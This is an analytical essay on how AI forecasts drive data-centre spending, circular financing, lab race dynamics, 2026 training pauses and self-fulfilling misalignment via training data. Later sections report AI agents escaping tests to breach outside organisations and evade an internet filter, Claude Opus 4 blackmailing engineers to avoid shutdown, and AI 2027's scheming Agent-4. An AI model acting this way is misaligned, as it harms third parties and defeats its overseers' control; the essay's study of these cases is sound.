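Large technology companies can no longer comfortably pay for data centres out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, nearly all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they spent $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025.

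In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, foresaw the shift to borrowing. Its bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) concluded that the boom would last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations, and noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in the debt market. By late November, the largest data-centre operators had raised more than $300 billion in bonds that year, according to Bloomberg figures in Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

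Other commitments have grown even faster than bonds. Typically, a large technology company signs a long lease on a data centre that a smaller developer has not built yet, and the developer uses the lease to borrow money for construction. Under US accounting rules, the lease doesn't appear on the large company's balance sheet until the building is ready to use. The Irish Times' *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) reports Federal Reserve figures for seven companies, which will have about $800 billion of AI-related debt on their balance sheets at the end of 2026. They have also signed over $1 trillion of leases that have not begun, and over $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

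The European Central Bank counted $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the same seven companies plus Anthropic, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. The two totals cover many of the same contracts, so adding them would count those contracts twice.

Such contracts can outlast the forecasts behind them. If investors halve their expectations next year, a company with a fifteen-year lease will still owe the rent, and the developer will probably still finish the building. New projects are more exposed, because they still need financing. The BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in financing (Fortune, 2026), and the Bank of England has found that some private lenders are already becoming choosier. A fall in confidence would therefore stop new contracts well before it reduced the compute in use.

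### Companies that invest in their customers

In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion to come first and the rest subject to conditions. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud computing. Spread evenly, the new commitment is $12.5 billion a year, so the first instalment of the investment would cover more than a year of the extra purchases. Microsoft and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a similar deal with Anthropic in November 2025. They offered to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. Both examples come from Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026).

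People call these arrangements circular financing. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin, measured how common they are among 1,246 AI companies between 2021 and 2025. They called an investment circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any time in those five years. They found the following:

- AI companies accounted for 55.2% of the value of investment coming into AI companies.
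- Of the value of the deals in which AI companies invested, 28.7% was in other AI companies.
- Of the deals between AI companies, 16.1% were circular, and these made up 46.4% of the value.
- In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor sold its products to the company it invested in.

The percentages by value overstate how much money AI companies gave one another. Frost and colleagues could see only the total size of each deal, so they counted all of it even if other investors supplied most of the money. If one AI company and nine pension funds each put $1 billion into a developer, the full $10 billion counts as investment from an AI company. The percentages also don't measure how much of the money the recipients spent with their investors. But they are good evidence that the largest deals are usually between companies that also do business together, which is unusual elsewhere. Among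 suppliers of compute and infrastructure, 15.2% of customer relationships also involve financing, compared with 3.3% in a broad sample of US firms, according to Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*.

Circular deals make the feedback loop harder to interpret. If a chipmaker invests in a developer and the developer buys its chips, the chipmaker's sales rise. An analyst may take those sales as proof of demand and raise her forecast, even though the chipmaker's own money paid for them. Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telephone equipment, similarly lent customers money to buy their products before the telecoms bubble burst. When customers failed, a supplier could lose both its sales and its loans.

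There are also sound reasons for these deals. A chipmaker can see how heavily a customer uses its products, so it may judge the customer better than a bank could. The customer, in turn, secures scarce chips. Some deals are also smaller than announced. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but later reports put a new investment at $30 billion, according to Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* (2026). Such an announcement works as a forecast, since investors may respond to the $100 billion years before anyone pays it.

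### From data centres to better models and new forecasts

The money almost certainly reaches chipmakers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in April 2026.

It is less clear how much of this compute trains better models, because companies also use it to serve customers. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its new AI app, Muse, needed a lot of compute to run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research experiments, and only a small part to the final training runs of the models it released. Experiments also improve models, but no scaling law predicts by how much.

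The last link is that better models raise forecasts, and surveys of AI researchers offer some evidence for it. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Many researchers probably changed their minds because of what they saw models do, although the two surveys didn't question exactly the same people. Investors don't always respond this way. In autumn 2026 they sold AI shares heavily even though cloud sales were growing fast.

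### An estimate of the effect on timing

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Take the higher figure, and assume that a milestone arrives when training compute reaches a certain level. If optimistic forecasts double every developer's budget once, and budgets then grow at the old rate from the higher base, compute is twice what it would have been at every later date. Compute would have doubled anyway after a time s for which 5^s = 2, so the milestone comes forward by

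s = ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a forecast that doubles it brings a date forward by six months, because the doubling would have happened six months later anyway. This estimate has large gaps, but it shows why even a very influential forecast may move a date by less than people expect.

The estimate is too high if compute grows less than spending. For example, if budgets double but the extra demand raises chip prices by 40%, compute rises by a factor of only 2/1.4, and the milestone moves by under three months. The estimate is also too high if developers spend the extra money on serving customers, or if the boom ends in a crash that cuts later budgets.

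The estimate is too low if forecasts change the growth rate itself. Suppose a milestone needs 100 times today's compute. Reaching it takes 4.2 years if compute grows threefold a year and 2.9 years if it grows fivefold. If belief in AGI raises growth from the slower rate to the faster one, it brings the milestone forward by about 16 months. The loop can also repeat. If a first doubling of compute produces a better model that persuades investors to fund another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, the total is two doublings, or about ten months at fivefold growth. The threefold rate and the size of each repeat are invented. The estimate also omits better algorithms and the possibility that improved AI speeds up AI research.

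Nobody knows how much of today's spending depends on forecasts. A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), estimates a related quantity: how much AI companies overinvest as they compete for a few dominant positions. Each company ignores what its rivals lose, so together they invest more than is best for society. Based on company accounts and published deals, the estimate is an excess of about 50%, or about 200% where demand responds less to price. Even if forecasts caused the whole excess and all of it went into training, a milestone would arrive only about three months earlier with the 50% excess (ln 1.5 / ln 5) and about eight months earlier with the 200% excess. In the model, though, the excess comes from competition, which would produce some of it even if every forecast were modest.

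### What belief cannot buy quickly

Electricity is one limit. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Wang and Chen. Data centres also need grid connections, sites and permits. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Voters opposed data centres in state ballots in November. Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, expected some projects to move to friendlier states but warned that finding new sites, power and approvals takes time (quoted by Martin in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*).

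The supply of memory chips also limits how quickly extra money can expand AI computing. An AI processor needs fast memory beside it to hold the model it is running, and only a few companies make that memory. New factories take years to build, so during a shortage extra spending mostly raises the price.

Data and algorithms are harder still to order in advance. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model four times its size, but on much more text, and Chinchilla performed better. Compute is worth less to a developer that lacks enough good data. Money can pay for more data and for researchers to seek better methods, but discoveries can't be scheduled like chip deliveries. These limits mostly slow the loop without breaking it, since high expectations also attract investment in power stations and memory factories that later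 ease them.

### Whether spending simply follows revenue

A sceptic could argue that demand explains the spending without forecasts: models improved, customers paid for them, and companies built capacity to serve them. Microsoft's sales from Azure, its cloud computing division, grew 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month at the end of March. Wang and Chen weighed evidence of this kind and called AI a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of it. They found that revenue strongly supported the large public companies that supply infrastructure, but gave much less support to private model developers and speculative data centres.

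Revenue explains well why companies are building at all, but not how much they are building. Capital spending at the four largest spenders rose 93% in a year while the cash from their operations rose 24%, and they are borrowing against sales they have not made. Even the orders that cloud companies hold depend partly on forecasts. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which is about ten years of revenue at the rate OpenAI reported the following March. When Microsoft builds to fill that order, it is acting on OpenAI's forecast of enormous sales growth, which may prove right.

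Successfully building AI capacity may also make forecasts of high returns wrong. In The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*, BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul said that the more capacity the sector builds, the more productive AI must be to justify it. Farmers in Buck's wheat example can likewise bring down a predicted high price by responding to it. The same investment could therefore make a forecast of powerful AI come true and a forecast of high profits from AI fail.

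### Careers and hiring

Timelines influence researchers as well as investors. A student who expects AGI in four years has little reason to start a five-year doctorate, and may join an AI company instead. If many students reason this way, companies gain staff sooner and universities lose some of the researchers who would have developed the next decade's methods. High expectations also raise the value of AI companies' shares, which makes the shares they offer recruits more attractive.

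The same forecast can also lead people away from building AI. In 2025 the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, partly because it thought AGI could arrive by 2030, and it mainly encourages people to work on reducing the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. These cases suggest that forecasts may influence careers, but they are too few to show whether forecasts have sped up or slowed AI development.

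Employers outside the AI industry have acted on what they expect AI to do. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or suspend hiring for back-office jobs, and that he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30% of them within five years. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the BIS found that more firms were using investor calls to signal plans to automate work and replace labour, but that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale.

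A forecast that AI will reduce hiring can fulfil itself even if AI can't do the work. Companies that believe it stop recruiting, so fewer graduates find jobs and hiring falls as predicted. This doesn't make it any more certain that AI can do those jobs. But the companies now have a stronger reason to make the technology work, and their spending on AI tools adds to the revenue that investors look at. They may also have to start hiring again. The Swedish payments company Klarna, which had stopped hiring and relied on AI for much of its customer service, began recruiting people for that work again in 2025 after its chief executive said cost-cutting had lowered quality.

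It's difficult to tell how many job cuts companies make because they expect AI to do the work. The BIS found that US industries more exposed to AI had seen larger gains in productivity and slower growth in employment, which fits both anticipation and real automation. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Others may cut jobs because they need the money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to reduce costs while it was spending $45.2 billion on capital projects in a single quarter. Researchers could separate some of these cases by checking whether a company froze hiring before its staff had used AI for the work in question, which would mean the company was acting on a forecast.

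## How forecasts provoke races, warnings and restrictions

Laboratories forecast their rivals as well as the technology. A company that expects a competitor to rush has a reason to rush too, and the competitor can reason the same way. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, and that each receives these (invented) payoffs:

| This laboratory's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
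|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 |
| Fast | 5 | 3 |

Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival will rush with probability q. Being careful then yields 6 − 6q on average and rushing yields 5 − 2q, so rushing is better whenever q is above one quarter.

A forecaster whom both laboratories trust can start a race by publishing a modest chance that each will rush. If she publishes 20%, both are careful. If she publishes 30%, both rush, and each gets 3 instead of 6.

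If rushing against a careful rival yields 8 instead of 5, rushing yields 8 − 5q on average, where q is the probability that the rival rushes. That is 2 + q more than being careful yields, so rushing is better whatever q is. Both laboratories therefore rush and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and call the game with the 5 an assurance game. A forecast of what the rival will do changes a laboratory's best choice only in the assurance game.

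Forecasts of what the winner will gain can change which game laboratories are playing. If w is the payoff for rushing alone, a laboratory should rush once q, the chance that its rival rushes, exceeds (6 − w)/(9 − w). That threshold is 25% when w is 5, about 14% when w is 5.5, and zero when w is 6. Persuading laboratories that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else raises w, so they will rush at a lower q. If w rises above 6, a laboratory does better by rushing even if it is sure its rival won't.

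A credible warning has the opposite effect. Suppose w is 8, but a laboratory comes to believe that rushing has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Rushing alone is then worth 4, and rushing together 1.5. The laboratory should again be careful if it expects its rival to be, and should rush only if q is above about 57%. In this example, any believed chance of disaster above 25% ends the prisoner's dilemma.

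### Which game the AI race resembles

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as the risks of having one, including laboratories cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict between states. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that might encourage cooperation. Such descriptions make most sense in an assurance game, where they can lower q. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would help only if they also changed what laboratories expected to gain or lose.

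According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American officials came to believe after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The third belief makes winning a race seem more valuable. Together, these beliefs supported a policy of slowing China down by denying it advanced chips. The Biden administration had imposed its first sweeping chip controls a month before ChatGPT's release, so the forecasts that spread afterwards can't have caused them, though concern about AGI was already part of the reasoning.

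Several officials in the Trump administration don't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Yet the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The idea of a race therefore persisted without the AGI forecast, but the policy changed. Officials who expect AGI want to keep chips from China, while officials who want the world to depend on American technology have a reason to sell China chips.

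Some people who warn of a race also profit from it. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, arguing that it would let China take the lead.

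China's plans offer little evidence that its government is racing to AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, as a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it, and a shortage of chips may be holding the companies back.

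If American officials overestimate q, their estimate could become accurate, because Chinese officials would see the United States rushing and have more reason to rush themselves. An article in Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article's author wrote a paper with him, so their opinions are not independent. The article also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but it describes a necessary step in a self-fulfilling race, in which one country's words change the argument inside the other.

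On this evidence, the contest between the American and Chinese governments looks closer to an assurance game than race rhetoric implies. China has less compute and is pursuing other goals, so American restraint would not obviously give it a decisive victory. Competition among American companies may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that slows down can quickly lose customers and staff to rivals.

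### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an AI race, is also a warning against one. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its models to speed up AI research. China responds by merging its best laboratories around a company called DeepCent, and steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By March, OpenBrain's AI can do the work of the best human programmers. By September, the company has a model, Agent-4, that is better than any human at AI research and is secretly working against its instructions.

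In October an employee leaks a memo about the problem to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. They know DeepCent is only two months behind, and the story branches depending on what they decide.

In the "race" ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs successors loyal to itself, and governments and companies hand them more and more decisions. The United States and China agree on a peace deal in which both rely on a new, jointly designed AI, but neither country's AI shares its makers' goals. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

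In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer system whose reasoning people can follow. Its next models turn out to have the goals their developers intended, although the developers have only a few months to check. The United States and China again make a deal, but this time only the Chinese AI is misaligned. Humans survive, but a small group may end up with most of the power.

In *50*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Filan (2026) asked Eli Lifland why the team had written two endings when it thought the race ending more likely. Lifland said they wanted to show what success would require, and feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write an ending with a long slowdown, which would have given researchers more time to make AI safe, but could not find one that seemed realistic. He agreed that humanity is luckier in the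 slowdown ending than it should expect to be.

The introduction to *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as the goal and describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. But they also write in the introduction that they hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and Lifland told Filan that a story feels more pressing to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The team therefore wanted both to predict the future and to change how people prepared for it. If the race ending is a warning, they would be glad if it kept that ending from happening.

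*AI 2027* takes the year in its title from the median forecast that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by publication in April 2025, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Co-author Scott Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

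The authors chose the title "AI 2027" partly by polling one another. Kokotajlo recalled preferring "What 2027 looks like", after his earlier scenario "What 2026 looks like", but his colleagues persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. He now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Lifland said the name led readers to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining this, and they have since moved their dates later.

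Rodriguez and Cox put the scenario's total readership in the millions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and he confirmed this in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether, given the arms race, the government could pause if AI began to get out of control, and Vance replied that he didn't know. The interview shows that the scenario had reached the White House, but not that it had changed a decision there.

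**Some critics say the scenario feeds the race.** Soon after publication, Saffron Huang wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", in a post reproduced in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thought the authors' emphasis on their forecasting credentials would mislead people who had not thought much about AI. Others worry that such short timelines encourage fatalism or reckless acceleration to win, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026). Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction", but even fiction can influence a race if officials find it convincing.

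A footnote in *AI 2027*, quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post *se gyges response to ai 2027*, denies mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Its authors also wrote that they didn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they thought slowing down was better than racing. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a plan for what they did want, proposing an international deal under which the United States and China would verify each other's restraint and delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

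Their reply makes their intentions clear, but a forecast can start a race even if its author doesn't want one. The scenario raises both w and readers' estimates of the chance of disaster. Readers who believe all of it conclude that nobody wins the race, because the AIs end up in control. Readers who accept the forecast that AI will be powerful but not that it will be disloyal conclude that a lead of a few months could decide who rules the world, which gives them a stronger reason to rush than they had before. Some members of the committee in the story reason in much this way.

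Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* also questions the forecast of AI's power, raising two objections to the scenario's arms race. Small leads in AI may not grow into enormous ones, because AI research depends heavily on compute for experiments, which automated researchers can't supply. And a lead in AI may not give a country decisive military power, because new weapons would still face existing forces and nuclear deterrence. American officials in the scenario are "jubilant" when victory seems near, but the reviewer thinks real leaders would be frightened, since a rival that feared losing its deterrent might act first. That would lower w. But the reviewer concedes that the perception that AI *might* give a decisive advantage could be enough to start an arms race.

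American companies and officials had been describing AI as a race since at least 2017, so *AI 2027* can't have started that story. How much it added is uncertain. Lifland said that the attention it received was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that many readers had moved in the right direction by accepting that AGI could come quickly. But a reader who now expects AGI sooner may want either to slow AI development or to win the race.

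### Why a good warning can look wrong

A warning defeats itself if people believe it and do enough to prevent the disaster. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate change, where policymakers read forecasts of extreme warming and invest in green technology, which makes extreme warming less likely. People also build dikes in response to flood warnings and change their behaviour in response to pandemic warnings.

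Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if nobody acts, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough action to lower that chance by five points. If the forecast is p, the resulting chance is 0.2 − 0.5p. Publishing a forecast of 20% lowers the chance to 10%, so that forecast overstates the danger. The only accurate forecast is about 13.3%, because publishing it lowers the chance to the same number. But people are then in more danger than if the forecast had been 20%.

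Unfolding Atlas suggests that climate scientists fear that forecasts allowing for society's response would weaken the worry behind that response. This might explain why they sound more alarmed in the popular media than in scientific papers, although the article offers no data on this. If the audience notices deliberate overstatement, it will give the next warning less weight, and the same forecast will then prompt less action.

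In this example, there is no disaster about 87% of the time after the accurate forecast and 90% of the time after the alarming one, so the forecaster will probably look wrong either way.

People who issue warnings can also underestimate the response, which the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls "sleepwalk bias". In a roundup of reactions to its scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project stood by a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, despite the arrival of AIs with advanced hacking skills. In the scenario, the figure reaches 20% only after a leak in October. If people react earlier and more strongly than that, the scenario's race ending becomes less likely than the project thought, and its warning may be part of the reason.

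### What caused the pauses and restrictions of 2026

The first notable change of 2026 made restraint less likely. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that govern how it handles dangerous models. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new rules, Anthropic would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

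This change rested on an expectation about rivals. A company that refuses to pause unless it is ahead reasons like the laboratory in the game, which gets nothing for being careful while its rival rushes. The change also raises other companies' estimate of q, because it shows them that Anthropic is more likely to keep going. Anthropic could have adopted the same policy without any forecast, simply because it wanted to keep growing, and the published reason isn't enough to tell which motive it had.

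The summer's pauses followed incidents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest unreleased models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

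Anthropic's pause followed a similar pattern. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

People had warned for years that AI agents might break out of their tests, but those warnings alone had not led either company to pause its training in this way. They probably did influence how the companies responded to the incidents, though. OpenAI, for example, had already written a scale of cyber danger, forecasting dangers that no model yet posed. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level, "Critical", and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. An internal forecast prompted this restriction,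 although it came less than three weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, is a clear case of a forecast leading to a public commitment. Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

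The proposal on evaluators suits an assurance game well, because rivals have less reason to suspect a laboratory of rushing if outsiders can see whether it is being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would want to rush even after the evaluators had reassured it about its rivals, so the proposal would also need a penalty for rushing. The summer's incidents may also explain why Altman agreed so quickly, since OpenAI had already paused training once.

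Any effect of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to establish. A letter commits its signatories to very little, so it can lower the chance of a disaster only if a company or government does something it would not otherwise have done. Incidents had already given reason for the pauses in July and August, and Amodei had his own reasons for making Anthropic's commitment.

OpenAI paused again after the essay, and by 25 September had said it would halt all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the decision to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Amodei's essay may also have made the pause easier, because OpenAI's main rival had just argued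 publicly for a slower pace, which would lower OpenAI's estimate of q. But the essay and the pause were less than two weeks apart, and nobody can say whether OpenAI would have kept training without the essay.

These pauses are only weak evidence against a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which no company would stop while its rivals carried on. Stopping all work for two weeks would delay a company's next milestone by about two weeks, and letting another agent escape might harm the company far more.

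The votes against data centres in November's state ballots need a different explanation. Whatever they think about AGI, people who live near a proposed site may object to its noise, its use of water and land, or its effect on their electricity bills. Transformer reports that Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, has blamed coordinated Chinese propaganda for turning Americans against data centres, but local objections are a simpler explanation.

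Forecasts still contributed indirectly, by attracting some of the money for the buildings that voters then opposed. So a forecast of rapid progress can provoke resistance from people who have never read it.

Fear of AI may also have increased the vote against data centres, since a ballot gives people who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity something specific to oppose. Researchers could estimate how much it contributed by comparing results by distance from the proposed sites. If local effects drove the vote, opposition should be strongest near the sites, whereas general fear of AI should produce similar opposition in districts far from any site.

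## Forecasts about AI in the data that train AI

Forecasts can also influence AI through training data, even if they don't change anyone's mind, because developers train language models on text that includes those forecasts. A model trained on many predictions that AI will deceive its developers may become more likely to deceive them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

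### How a model could act on a prediction

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Some developers add a midtraining stage between the two, using a smaller set of chosen documents.

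A prediction in the pretraining text could affect the finished assistant in four steps:

1. To predict text well, the model learns how different characters tend to behave, including the AI systems in novels, safety research and forecasts.
2. Post-training teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant.
3. The assistant meets a situation that post-training did not cover, such as a threat to shut it down.
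4. It falls back on what it learned about AI systems in such situations. If most of them resisted, it may resist too.

A version of this worry appears in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which treats a language model as a predictor of text. If the text it is predicting would come from a hostile AI, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) describe a later account, in which pretraining teaches a model a large cast of characters and post-training assembles the assistant from them. Both accounts are hypotheses about what happens inside a model, and researchers have mostly tested them by changing what a model reads and seeing how it then behaves.

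### Adding and removing text about AI

In what they describe as the first controlled study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and film plots. AI systems misbehaved in the third model's synthetic documents and behaved well in the fourth's.

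The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Some came from *AI 2027*. One puts the model in the position of Agent-4, the scenario's disloyal AI, and asks whether to build a successor that shares its developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. This is how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

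| What the model read | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% shows little inclination either way. The stronger evidence is that the rate fell to 31% when Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, and to 9% when they added good examples. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to other questions. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

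The added documents portrayed AI systems acting, and few would strictly count as forecasts. They totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 55,000 times as many as a novel-length forecast would contain, at perhaps 100,000 tokens. A single forecaster's effect through training data is therefore probably negligible, though the combined effect of everything people write about AI may not be.

Anthropic studied the question in its own models after Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of runs (Anthropic, *Teaching Claude why*). In the longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame post-training, which had consisted mostly of chat and had not covered AI acting on its own with tools. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.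 In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

They then trained models on invented stories about admirable AI, none of them about blackmail, and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. In their best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the company went further on X, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

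The experiments show that stories about AI behaving well reduce blackmail. They don't show that stories about AI behaving badly caused it, because Anthropic did not retrain Claude without those stories to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Another remedy, which used no stories about AI, worked at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, and misbehaviour on their tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

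Models can also learn bad behavior from stories about humans. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on short stories in which human helpers gave good advice until somebody insulted them, and harmful advice afterwards. The assistant then did the same in a new setting, telling a rude user to bypass a circuit breaker that kept tripping. A model could therefore learn to resist shutdown from fiction about cornered people, even if nobody had written a forecast about AI.

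### Whether later training removes the effect

Post-training weakened the effect that Tice and colleagues found but didn't remove it. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with examples of good behaviour. The model pretrained with examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model. But when they added bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could outlast post-training.

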